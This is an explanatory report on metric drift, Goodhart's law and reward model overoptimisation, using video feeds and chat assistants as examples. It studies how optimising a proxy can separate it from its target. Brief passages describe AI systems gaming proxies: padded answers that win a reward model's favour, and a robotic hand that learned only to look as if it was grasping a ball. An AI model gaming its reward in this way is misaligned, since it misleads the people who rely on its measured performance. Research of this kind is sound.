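# Using human review to catch metric drift in deployed machine learning systems

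## What deployed systems are measured by, and what can drift

Metric drift is a change over time in how well a number tracks the thing it stands for. It arises wherever a company uses a number to steer a machine learning system (a program whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from hand-written rules), such as a video feed, content filter or chat assistant. Operators choose a number, such as minutes watched or the share of removals that software makes, because it is cheap and quick to collect and has so far risen and fallen with something they care about more. The number can keep rising after the two stop moving together, so operators need another way to detect the drift. One way is to have people directly judge a sample of what the system does.

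### A feed that ranks by watch time

YouTube's home page is a convenient example because the company's engineers have described it publicly. *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016), The Morning Paper's digest of a paper by those engineers, describes two stages. One model narrows millions of videos to a few hundred candidates for each user. Another scores each candidate, and the page lists them by score.

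The score estimates expected watch time. The engineers train the model on past appearances of videos on users' screens, weighting each click by how long the user then watched. Suppose 1,000 appearances led to 20 clicks and 100 minutes of viewing. The model learns odds of 100 divided by the 980 appearances without a click, or 0.102, which is close to the average of 0.1 minutes watched per appearance.

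YouTube ultimately wants satisfied viewers, but its engineers conceded that "we rarely observe the ground truth of user satisfaction". A system's *target* is what its operator wants it to achieve, and targets are usually costly or slow to measure. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity used in place of the target. In a 2012 blog post, quoted in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020), Google openly used minutes watched as a proxy for satisfaction, saying that more viewing "signals to us that they're happier with the content they've found".

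Thomas and Uminsky argue that any metric is just a proxy, and give an example from medical prediction. Researchers looked for the entries in a patient's record that best predict a stroke, and found accidental injury, benign breast lumps and colonoscopy among them. The data recorded billing codes for people who had seen a doctor and received a diagnosis, not strokes themselves, so the model had largely picked out people who use health care a lot.

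*Optimisation pressure* is how strongly a system, or the people building it, selects for a high value of the proxy. A watch-time figure that someone glances at once a quarter is under almost no pressure. The same figure is under a lot of pressure when a ranking model uses it to pick ten videos out of three hundred on every visit, and the people who make the videos know this.

Even without pressure on the metric, watch time is only a loose measure of what viewers enjoy. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) discusses YouTube Shorts, a feed of short videos, where a long watch may reflect enjoyment or passivity, and a short one may reflect dislike, quick satisfaction or a search for something else. Watch time can also favour long videos. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond a Scalar* that ten seconds is nearly the whole of a 12-second video but an early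 exit from a 60-second one. Dividing watch time by video length can reverse the bias, so that it favours short videos. Gaps like these make watch time a poor proxy in some cases, but they can stay the same for years, and drift occurs only when a gap widens or narrows.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The worry that a measure becomes unreliable once people use it for control is older than deployed machine learning systems. In the early 1970s, central banks began using the money supply to guide their efforts to control inflation. Each tended to choose the measure of money that had so far had the most stable relation to incomes. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down. In an encyclopedia entry that circulates online as *Goodhart's law* (2018), the British economist Charles Goodhart recalled that the breakdowns seemed most extreme in the measures the banks had chosen, although the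 oil shock and the boom and bust of 1973–74 might have disturbed any of them. Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that any pattern in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

The entry describes this as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on only limited observation. The observation could also have a more mundane explanation, since whoever picks the series with the best past record should expect it to do somewhat worse afterwards.

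The American psychologist Donald Campbell formulated a similar law at about the same time as Goodhart, and arguably earlier, according to Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). Campbell argued that the more a society uses an indicator to make decisions, the more people will corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his examples was the clearance rate, the share of crimes that police solve. Departments under pressure to raise it left complaints off the books, and burglars could get lighter sentences by confessing to more break-ins, some of which they had probably not committed. This damaged the work of the courts as well as the statistic. Similarly, if a feed rewards clicks and uploaders respond with misleading titles, the click count becomes a worse measure and the videos themselves get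 worse.

The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which is about the audit of British universities. Strathern uses "target" for the proxy, the number that people aim at, whereas the target as defined above is what they wanted in the first place.

The slogan is also rather absolute. Manheim and Garrabrant give a more usable definition, in which a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They distinguish several mechanisms that can cause this, and the amount of optimisation pressure matters in all of them.

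### Who does the optimising

The ranking model is only one of the things that select for watch time in a video feed. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on a day-long workshop with 18 participants from seven large platforms, universities and a research institute. It lists four things that "maximising" a number can mean for a platform. Two terms help in reading the list. A *holdout* is a random group of users kept on an older or simpler version of the system for comparison. *Prevalence* is the share of all views that went to content breaking a given rule.

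| Level | Who or what selects | Time span | Typical numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company goal | Executives, or a team with a standing goal | Open-ended | Daily active users, revenue, prevalence |
| Team goal against a holdout | A team comparing users who have its new features with users who do not | 6 to 12 months | Change in impressions, daily users or quality |
| Launch decision | Staff deciding whether a feature ships after an experiment | 1 to 2 weeks | Change in clicks, impressions or quality |
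| Term in the ranking formula | The algorithm, for each user and item | Every time the feed loads | Predicted chance of a click, predicted quality |

Only the bottom row describes something an algorithm does. A team that tries forty changes to a feed in a year and ships the ten that most increase watch time is selecting for watch time, even if the ranking formula has no watch-time term. A team can therefore delete a proxy from the code and still optimize for it.

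The same metric can also lead to opposite conclusions when it is used for a launch decision and for a team goal. Cunningham and colleagues cite YouTube's decision to rank trashy and tabloid-style videos lower. After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5%. By three months, it had recovered and had risen relative to a holdout group's. A launch decision based on the first few weeks of watch time would have rejected the change, while a team goal with a longer horizon would have rewarded it. A short-run measure used to predict a change's long-run effect is called a *surrogate*, and early watch time would have been a bad one in this case.

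### Data drift, concept drift and metric drift

*Data drift* is a change in the inputs that a deployed system receives. YouTube's users upload hours of video every second, so a model trained on last month's videos keeps receiving videos with subjects and creators that were not in its training data.

*Concept drift* is a change in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. For example, football fans may watch much less of a match preview the day after the match than they would have that afternoon. The video and the fans are the same, but the correct prediction of watch time is lower. YouTube's engineers had a problem of this kind with models that were biased towards the past. They added the age of each training example as an input, then set it to zero when making live predictions. According to The Morning Paper, this made the predictions follow actual viewing much more closely.

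"Metric drift" has no standard meaning. People may use it for any movement in a tracked number, such as a fall in accuracy, or for a change in how a company computes the number. From here on, *metric drift* means a change over time in how well a proxy tracks its target, whatever the cause.

A change to the product can make a metric less informative even if nobody games it. Click-through rate is an example. On a page of thumbnails, a click expresses a choice, if sometimes an ill-informed one. In a feed that starts the next video automatically, there is nothing to click, and Liu and colleagues observe that click-through signals then carry little information about interest. *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026) goes further and calls click-through rate a misleading proxy for satisfaction in such feeds.

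YouTube stopped using clicks as its main guide for ranking videos because people could click on a video without finding what they wanted. *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) compared ranking by clicks to suggesting a television show because many people had briefly flipped to the channel. YouTube's 2021 account of the system describes a tennis fan who looks for Wimbledon highlights and clicks through one video after another of people talking about the match. When YouTube added watch time to the ranking in 2012, views immediately fell by 20%, and the company accepted the loss. These accounts do not show whether clicks had become a worse guide over the years or had been a poor one from the start. Only the former would be metric drift, and telling the two apart requires measuring viewers' satisfaction directly at two different dates.

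An operator who monitors only data drift and concept drift can miss metric drift. For example, a standard test of a watch-time model compares predicted watch time with actual watch time. This test doesn't measure satisfaction, so the model's errors can shrink even as viewers grow unhappy with the time they spend on the site.

### Asking people

Evidence about the target must ultimately come from people. The most plentiful kind is *engagement*, the recorded actions users take on an item, such as clicks, likes, comments and watch time. Operators can also survey users about one item or their experience as a whole. Paid raters score items against written guidelines, and experts judge items that raters cannot. A *labeller* is whoever or whatever applies a label, and may be a user, a rater, an expert or, nowadays, a language model. A *gold set* is a batch of items that experts have labelled so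 that the operator can check other labellers against it.

YouTube uses all four human sources. Its system takes in clicks, watch time, shares, likes and dislikes. Its surveys ask viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and only videos with four or five stars count towards what the company calls "valued watchtime". Human evaluators assess the quality of information in videos and channels, and certified experts, such as doctors, help with health content. These sources measure different things. YouTube gives the example of a viewer who is very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. That viewer's five-star rating is good evidence of satisfaction, but if the company also aims not to misinform people, it needs an evaluator to assess the video.

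Engagement logs and surveys also differ in coverage. A platform logs watch time for nearly every view, but it shows surveys on few views because asking interrupts people. In *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026), the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" appeared on about 0.5% of views. However, Cunningham and colleagues explain that a platform can show a survey to a random sample, while a small and unrepresentative fraction of users produces much of the engagement. Survey results become less representative when only certain people answer.

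These sources make possible a check with four steps: sample, judge, compare with the proxy, and decide. Suppose a video platform draws 5,000 views at random each month. These views form an *audit sample*, a set of items drawn with known probabilities from live traffic and judged only to measure the system, never to train it. The platform asks each viewer the same question about the video they watched, and each answer is a *human judgement*. It then compares the answers with the proxy. Suppose that in January 70% of the views in the top tenth by predicted watch time received four or five stars, against 50% of the rest, and that in June the figures are 58% and 50%. The top tenth's lead has shrunk from 20 percentage points to 8, which can happen even while total watch time rises. The platform then decides whether to investigate further, change the formula, find another proxy or leave the system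 as it is.

YouTube runs a related loop. It has trained a model to predict how every viewer would answer the star survey, and it keeps some real answers out of the training to compare with the predictions. This tests how well the model predicts survey answers, but not whether the stars track what viewers value. Such predictions can be poor. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of only about 0.2 between them and actual answers. Developers of chat assistants also face the question of whether ratings track what people value when they train a *reward model* on people's preferences between answers and then use its score to train the assistant, because the human judgement has then become part of a proxy.

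A human judgement is closer to the target than watch time is, but it also has measurement errors. Several workshop participants had often found that users' answers differ significantly depending on whether a survey asks if a post angers them or if they expect it to anger others. Others said that it is hard to get answers other than four or five on a five-point scale, which may be why one YouTube survey offered "not good" as its only negative option and ran up to "absolutely outstanding". If a platform switched between these two kinds of scale, its satisfaction figures would change even if the videos and viewers' opinions of them did not.

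## Why pushing on a proxy separates it from its target

Errors in a measurement do little harm until someone acts on it. When operators select items for their high scores, they also select for the errors that raised those scores, and stricter selection gives the errors more weight. The harm depends on the kind of error. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms by which a proxy can separate from its target.

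### Four mechanisms

*Regressional* failure is the mildest kind, and it affects every inexact metric. The proxy equals the target plus some noise, so the items with the highest scores tend to be both good and lucky. Suppose a video feed fills its top slots by predicted watch time. Some of those videos deserve their slots, while others got them by chance, perhaps because their first few hundred viewers happened to be fans. Reviewers would find the top videos better than average but not as good as expected from their scores. They would find no common fault, and videos with even higher scores would still tend to be better.

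*Extremal* failure comes from pushing the proxy into a range where nobody has checked it. The operator may have fitted too simple a rule to ordinary cases, or the relation between proxy and target may change beyond some point. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give an example from chat assistants. If longer answers are always better in the comparisons used for training, a reward model may learn to reward length even well past the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues had seen trained models write very long answers where people would have preferred a short one. A reviewer would find that judgement and score agree over the ordinary range but disagree among the top-scoring cases, which would all look odd in the same way.

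*Causal* failure happens when someone acts on a feature that accompanies the target but doesn't cause it. Suppose that people who complete their profile on a social network are more satisfied a year later, because keen users are more likely both to complete it and to be satisfied. A team that nags everybody to complete their profile will raise the completion rate without changing satisfaction. The team can detect this with a holdout of users who aren't nagged, because completion will still predict satisfaction among them but not among the rest. Answer length can fail in the same way. If informative answers tend to be long, padding an answer makes it longer but no more informative.

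*Adversarial* failure requires other people with their own goals, such as uploaders who write misleading titles for a feed that rewards clicks. Manheim and Garrabrant cite the perhaps legendary cobra breeders of colonial India, who raised snakes to collect the British bounty on dead ones. The signs of this failure are that the gap between the score and human judgement opens after people learn the rule, is widest among accounts that profit from it, and returns in a new form after a fix.

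These signs follow from the definitions, and nobody has validated them as diagnostic tests. The mechanisms often occur together. A feed may promote a misleading video partly because its uploader gamed the title and partly because its early viewers were unusual. Separating the mechanisms still helps, because more data reduces random noise but doesn't discourage uploaders from gaming titles.

### When the errors are normal

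Regressional failure is simple to calculate. Suppose each video has a true value V and a score M = V + E, where V and the error E are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their variances add up to 2, so M has a standard deviation of about 1.41.

The top 0.1% of a standard normal variable averages 3.37, so the top 0.1% of videos by M average 3.37 × 1.41, or about 4.76, on M. Since V and E contribute equally to the variance of M, each accounts on average for half of a high score, and the chosen videos average 2.38 on V. Selecting directly on V would have given an average of 3.37. Selecting on M still improves V, but M overstates the gain by a factor of two.

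That factor is the same however hard the operator selects. In general, the target's share of the gain is its variance divided by the sum of its variance and the errors' variance. If the errors had a variance of only 0.25, the videos' gain on the target would be 80% of their gain in score. Gao and colleagues conclude that errors of this kind alone can never make the target fall as the proxy rises.

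However, the correlation between M and V falls from 0.71 over all the videos to 0.25 within the top 0.1%, where scores differ little and luck explains more of the differences. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this the benign case, in which the correlation tends to zero as selection gets harder while the target keeps rising. They show that this also happens when normally distributed errors depend on the target, as long as the target varies more than the errors do. A reviewer who looks only at recommended videos could therefore find a weak correlation and wrongly conclude that the proxy has failed.

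### When the errors have heavy tails

A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as the value grows. Errors in watch time might have a heavy tail if a few people leave videos running overnight. As an example, E can keep its variance of 1 but follow a rescaled Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose tail is a power law. The table gives the average true value of the videos the operator keeps.

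| Share of videos kept | Selecting on V itself | Selecting on M, normal errors | Selecting on M, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 1.24 | 1.29 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 1.88 | 1.22 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.37 | 2.38 | 0.53 |
| Top 0.01% | 3.96 | 2.80 | 0.24 |

With heavy-tailed errors, the average value peaks at about 1.4 when the operator keeps the top 3% or 4%, and falls when the operator keeps a smaller fraction. At the top 10%, the heavy-tailed proxy does slightly better than the normal one because most of its errors are smaller, so a check at that level would not reveal a problem.

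The reason is how videos reach very high scores. A video can score 9 with a value of 4.5 and an error of 4.5, or with an average value and an error of 9. With normal errors, the first is about 600 million times as likely as the second. With the heavy-tailed errors, the second is over 1,000 times as likely as the first, so a very high score is mostly evidence of a very large error.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) works out when selecting on a proxy stops helping and when it harms. In its model, the target is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the proxy's errors follow an exponential distribution, the average target rises and then levels off as selection gets stricter. The expected remainder of an exponential error is the same however large the error already is, so past a certain threshold a higher score gives no more information about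 the target. If the errors follow a power law, the average target rises and then falls back to its value without selection.

During this decline, the correlation between score and quality among the top scorers turns negative. A poor item needs a larger error than a good one to clear the threshold. When errors follow a power law, items that needed larger errors to clear it also tend to exceed it by more, so the highest scores go disproportionately to poor items.

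El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that, in the power-law case, keeping less than about half of the candidates can be counterproductive when the correlation between proxy and target is 0.9. With a correlation of 0.99, the threshold is 14%. These figures assume that the target has a ceiling. In the example above, V has no ceiling, and stricter selection keeps helping until only the top 3% or 4% remain, even though the correlation is only 0.71. An operator therefore can't determine where to stop from the correlation alone.

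The target's tail matters too. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that if the target has a heavier tail than the errors, as it might when a few videos are far more valuable than the rest, the proxy becomes an excellent guide at the very top. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves related results for a wide class of distributions. When independent errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than the target, increasingly strong selection on the proxy brings the target's average back to what it would be without selection. When the errors have a light enough tail and the target has no upper limit, the target's average grows without limit.

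If the errors are independent of the target, selecting on M is never worse than picking at random, because a better video is always at least as likely to clear the threshold. Selection can do worse than random only if the errors depend on the target. Suppose the videos whose watch time most overstates their value are also the worst ones, such as gripping but false health advice. A high threshold then picks out the worst videos. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the average target falls without limit, even though the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the target. In an example by Majka and El-Mhamdi, the largest errors occur at the lowest targets, and selection drives the target to its minimum.

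A recommender can create such errors itself by changing the people who use it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated users whose tastes drift towards whatever the algorithm shows them, and a test that underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, test scores and true scores had a correlation of 0.8, but the algorithm with the best test score had a true score of 986, while the highest true score was 56,539. They present this toy simulation as suggestive, not as compelling evidence about real platforms.

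There is little direct evidence on whether deployed proxies have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that their scores mostly looked light-tailed, including those that one model gave to 16,000 texts written by a chat model. This evidence is reassuring but indirect, because they could observe only the scores, not the errors in them.

### What the proxy leaves out

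A proxy can also be accurate about everything it includes and still omit something important. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who values several attributes of the world and a system that changes the world to raise a score based on only some of them. They assume that more of each attribute is better and that every attribute uses up a limited resource, such as users' attention. The score rises with each attribute it includes, and the system eventually raises it as high as the resource allows.

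The first result is a proof that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could lower it a little and spend the freed resource on an attribute that counts toward the score. This would raise the score, so the state would not be final.

That need not be a disaster, since the omitted attribute may not matter much. Their main theorem gives two conditions under which it is. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The person's utility then eventually drops below any given level, whichever attributes the score includes and however the system pursues it. Diminishing returns are a typical reason the first condition holds.

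Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content feed whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. The designers' utility is the sum of these four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the feed starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement quality and 7 each for diversity and well-being, for a total utility of 16.

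Optimizing a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement quality can at first move the feed towards 5 each of revenue, engagement quality, diversity and well-being, which gives the best possible total of 20. But the proxy is only 10 at that point, and the system can raise it to 14.1 by reducing diversity and well-being to zero. The total is then also 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

Updating the proxy can prevent this loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the utility gained per extra unit of resource spent on it. In the example, sensitivity is 1 divided by twice the attribute's level. It starts at 0.5 for revenue and engagement quality and 0.07 for the other two, so revenue and engagement quality are the right pair for the proxy to count. When all four attributes are at 5, their sensitivities are equal, and beyond that point extra spending adds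 more utility if it goes to the omitted pair. The remedy is to rebuild the proxy at regular intervals from whichever attributes are most sensitive at the time.

This repair works only under further conditions:

- The system must not waste resources. It may reduce diversity, for instance, only where this buys more revenue or engagement. Without this condition, the only safe choice against the worst case is to switch the system off at once.
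- The system must change the world slowly enough that, between updates, a higher proxy still means higher utility.
- People must remain able to change the proxy or stop the system.
- They must know how much each attribute currently matters, including those that the proxy omits.

The last condition is hard for a platform to meet. In the example, the designers leave out well-being because it is extremely difficult to measure. The remedy therefore depends on someone being able to assess it another way, such as by human judgement, about as fast as the system changes things. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a system that leaves the omitted attributes untouched. In their model, combining this restriction with regular updates leads to the best possible state, but they acknowledge that both are difficult to implement.

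*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable system with a fixed objective provably produces catastrophic outcomes, while simple or random behaviour is safe. Limiting the system's capability by the right amount both averts catastrophe and yields valuable results.

Experiments in small artificial worlds suggest that such reversals are common but far from universal. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) studied programs that learn which actions earn the most reward. They gave each world, such as a grid of squares, a true reward and a series of proxies that resembled it to varying degrees. As they optimised the proxy harder, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments.

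One geometric explanation treats the possible ways of behaving as a shape with flat faces, and each reward as a direction. If the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the proxy's direction raises both at first. When the program reaches a face, it can only slide along it, and this new direction may lower the true reward. The true reward is more likely to start falling under stronger optimization, which carries the program along more faces, and less likely to when the angle between the two rewards is small.

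Karwowski and colleagues also derived a stopping rule. Given an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, it stops the optimisation before any true reward within that limit could start to fall. The rule prevented every reversal in their experiments, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. An operator who knows only roughly how good the proxy is can therefore avoid harm, but will often stop while more optimisation would still help.

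### A reward model in place of human judges

The most influential measurements of this rise and fall come from chat assistants. The simplest way to apply pressure to a chat assistant is *best-of-n sampling*. The model writes n answers to a prompt and the operator keeps the one that a reward model scores highest, so a larger n means more pressure.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) contains an example small enough to work through by hand. A chat model has three possible answers to a prompt:

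| Answer | How often the model writes it | True acceptability | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Bad | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward model ranks the two common answers correctly but overrates the rare, bad one. With no selection, average acceptability is 0.74. Best-of-four raises it to 0.84, since four attempts usually include the good answer. But each further attempt makes the bad answer more likely to appear, and it is selected whenever it does. Average acceptability falls below 0.74 by n = 19 and to 0.47 by n = 100. Meanwhile, the average reward model score rises at every step, from 0.55 to 0.64.

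In 2022, Gao and colleagues looked for the same pattern in models of the GPT-3 family. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 comparisons between answers, and the researchers used these to train reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers against one of these smaller models and used the 6-billion-parameter model to give each answer its "true" score.

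They measured pressure by *KL divergence*, which expresses how far the distribution of answers has moved from that of the original chat model. For best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 0.19 for n = 2 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. If d is the square root of this number, the true score changed by

d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants for a given reward model. The gain from light pressure depends mainly on α, and β determines how quickly the loss builds up. The true score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it still predicted the scores well. For reinforcement learning, which retrains the chat model itself, the formula was d(α − β ln d).

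Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. A bigger chat model gained less from optimisation, but its true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point had much the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall in true score mainly to extremal failure, and think their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately.

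Because a large model stands in for human judges, these results measure only how a small model's score separates from the large model's. They omit any gap between the large model's labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that was trained on human feedback and learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. Their experiment cannot detect that kind of failure because it treats the labels as the truth.

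### What later experiments confirmed and changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same curve for methods that train a chat model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4 as the judge, the reinforcement learning formula fitted the results well. A simple quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the general shape is better established than the exact formula.

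The true reward does not always improve and then decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) summarises an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) in which the true reward can also improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then improve. A reward model that adds the same constant to every score still ranks answers perfectly even though every score is wrong, so best-of-n does no harm at any n. The harm depends on whether the errors favour particular answers.

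Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Once the KL divergence exceeds that logarithm, further optimization does not raise the best achievable gain. Raising this limit by about 40% requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 1,000 to a million.

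Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. It explained 99% of the variation in the peak true reward for their smallest reward models, though a plain logarithm fitted those almost as well. The judge was again a model, this time with 70 billion parameters, and they left testing with human preferences to future work.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested whether new feedback repairs the proxy, as periodic updates do in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. In each of four rounds, they collected new comparisons from the latest chat model and retrained the reward model. Overoptimisation tended to decrease from round to round, and pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best. For most methods, the gains shrank after three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained after four.

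This broadly agrees with Gao and colleagues' prediction that the benefit would grow with the logarithm of the number of rounds. They also predicted that repeated rounds would not reduce regressional error. Wolf and colleagues simulated their labels with a 7-billion-parameter model, so their experiment does not show how well the repair works when tired or inconsistent people supply the feedback.

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used human ratings of machine-written summaries, translations and stories. Their method predicts, before anyone optimises the proxy, how much optimising it will raise human-rated quality. It estimates two numbers from a sample of items that several people have rated. One reflects the overall correlation between proxy and ratings, and the other reflects how the gain curve bends as selection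 concentrates on high proxy scores. Using both gave better predictions on new items than using the correlation alone, because two proxies with the same correlation can have gain curves that bend differently.

These forecasts cover only very gentle pressure, up to a KL divergence of 0.1, which is about half the divergence produced by choosing the better of two answers. When Choi and colleagues actually trained a model, the gain was about half the theoretical gain at the same divergence. The evidence that the target eventually falls under strong pressure therefore still comes, in all these chat-model experiments, from models used in place of people.

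### Why the proxy alone gives no warning

In the three-answer example, the proxy rises smoothly while the true value climbs and then collapses, so the scores alone don't reveal the turning point. A failing proxy can also produce higher scores than a working one. In the calculation with videos, the top 0.1% average 4.76 on M when the errors are normal and about 9 when they have heavy tails, but the true value of the heavy-tailed group is less than a quarter as large.

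A heavy tail in the scores is a reason for concern, but an operator can't tell from the scores alone whether extreme values of the target or extreme errors in the proxy produced it. The two have opposite consequences, so someone has to measure the target separately on at least some of the items.

Human review used to check a proxy must not share the proxy's errors. If paid raters also mistake length for quality, their judgements will support a reward model that favours long answers. Ratings also stop being an independent check once a company optimises for them, as happened with OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o. Sound judgements can also help an operator decide when to stop optimising. Karwowski and colleagues note that experts can directly estimate how far a proxy departs from the true reward, and a tighter estimate lets the operator optimise for longer before stopping.

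A random sample of 5,000 views contains on average only five from the top 0.1% by score, where heavy-tailed errors do the most damage. An audit sample therefore needs extra items from the top, drawn with known probabilities so that the operator can correct for the oversampling. It also needs lower-scoring items, so that the operator can compare average judgements at several score levels and see whether quality keeps rising with the score, levels off or turns down. The correlation within the top group is a less reliable check, because it can be weak even when the proxy works.

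A favourable result holds only for the pressure under which the operator tested the proxy. The heavy-tailed proxy in the table passes at the top 10% and fails at the top 0.1%, with the same videos and the same errors. A platform therefore needs a new check if it starts to rank ten times as many candidates for the same slots, or begins to pay uploaders by the minute watched, even if its proxy and formula stay the same.

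## Choosing a proxy and testing it before relying on it

The best time to test a proxy is before anyone has built a ranking formula or a team's goals around it. The steps are to phrase the target as a question, list several candidate proxies, test each against separate evidence about the target, and write down what each leaves out.

### From a goal to a written record

The question should be one a person can answer about a single item. Facebook and Instagram have asked users "Is this post worth your time?", one of several examples that Cunningham and colleagues collected. A user can answer that about a post they have just read, but can't tell from it whether the platform as a whole is good for them. But someone may enjoy each of ten similar videos and still be tired of them by the end, so the operator also needs to ask some users about their overall experience.

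Operators sometimes discover at this point that they don't know what their system predicts. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for health care organisations, describes a team whose leader says that its "risk engine" predicts risk. The developer's promotional material shows that the engine predicts how much each patient will cost over the next year. The team uses the engine to pick patients for a programme of extra help, so it wants to find patients with health needs that the programme could meet. The playbook calls cost the "actual target" and need the "ideal target"; this report calls them the proxy and the target.

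Sometimes people can't agree on the question because they want different things. Schools, for example, are supposed to prepare students for jobs, make them curious and turn them into informed citizens. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) argues that a metric built on incompatible goals is often worse than doing nothing, and recommends reaching a compromise on the goals first.

The candidate proxies should include some that are less convenient than those already in the logs. In a feed, these might be long comments, bookmarks and follows, since Cunningham and colleagues report that such active engagement tends to matter more for keeping users than passive engagement. Manheim suggests two exercises for narrowing the list. One is to ask whether raising the proxy would itself raise the target, which guards against causal failure. The other, "pre-gaming", is to imagine how somebody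 could get a high score without doing what the operator wants. Using several proxies helps only if the same trick doesn't work on all of them. For instance, testing students in more subjects doesn't prevent cheating.

The operator should then test each remaining candidate against a measure of the target from a different source. According to the playbook, basic checks of a model's accuracy cannot replace this test, because a model may predict the wrong thing very well. The operator should compare the proxy with the independent measure at several score levels and separately for different groups of people, then check whether changes that move one also move the other.

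The playbook recommends keeping the results in a table that, according to TechTarget, lists each algorithm's ideal target, actual target and risk of bias. What the proxy omits is also worth adding because, as Manheim points out, even a crude measure of a missing part can help. Manheim also advises scheduling reviews in advance, since metrics that work at first tend to go wrong as people's behaviour changes.

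### Why a correlation is not enough

The easiest test is to check whether the proxy and the target are correlated across users. This can mislead when something else, such as free time, raises both, as with the completed profiles described earlier.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) cites a 21-month experiment in which the music service Pandora varied how many advertisements listeners heard. Because the experiment had measured the true effects, researchers could check how well statistical methods recovered them from ordinary usage data. Even with rich controls, the methods often gave biased estimates, some with the wrong sign.

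Correlations across items can also mislead because users mostly see items that the system has already selected. Suppose quality and predicted engagement are unrelated among all posts, and a feed shows only posts for which the sum of the two is high enough. A low-quality post then appears only if its predicted engagement is high, so the two will look negatively related among the posts that users see. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a platform therefore can't infer the underlying relation from the posts in a ranked feed, although many participants in their workshop thought they had enough other evidence that it is often negative.

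A more useful test is to change the proxy and see whether the target changes too. Platforms can do this with A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of a product. If the versions that raise watch time also tend to raise viewers' ratings of the videos, the platform has some evidence that pursuing watch time helps.

Even a large collection of A/B tests can produce a false correlation. Imagine that a platform randomly divides its users into pairs of groups and gives every group the same product. By chance, some groups will contain a larger share of keen users, who click more in the first week and visit more later on. A plot of several hundred such pairs would therefore suggest that raising clicks raises later visits. Real tests have the same problem when their effects are small compared with these chance differences. Sigerson and colleagues describe one remedy, which is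 to split the users in each test at random into two halves, then measure the effect on the proxy in one half and the effect on the target in the other. The true effects are the same in both halves, but the chance differences are independent and so don't create a false correlation.

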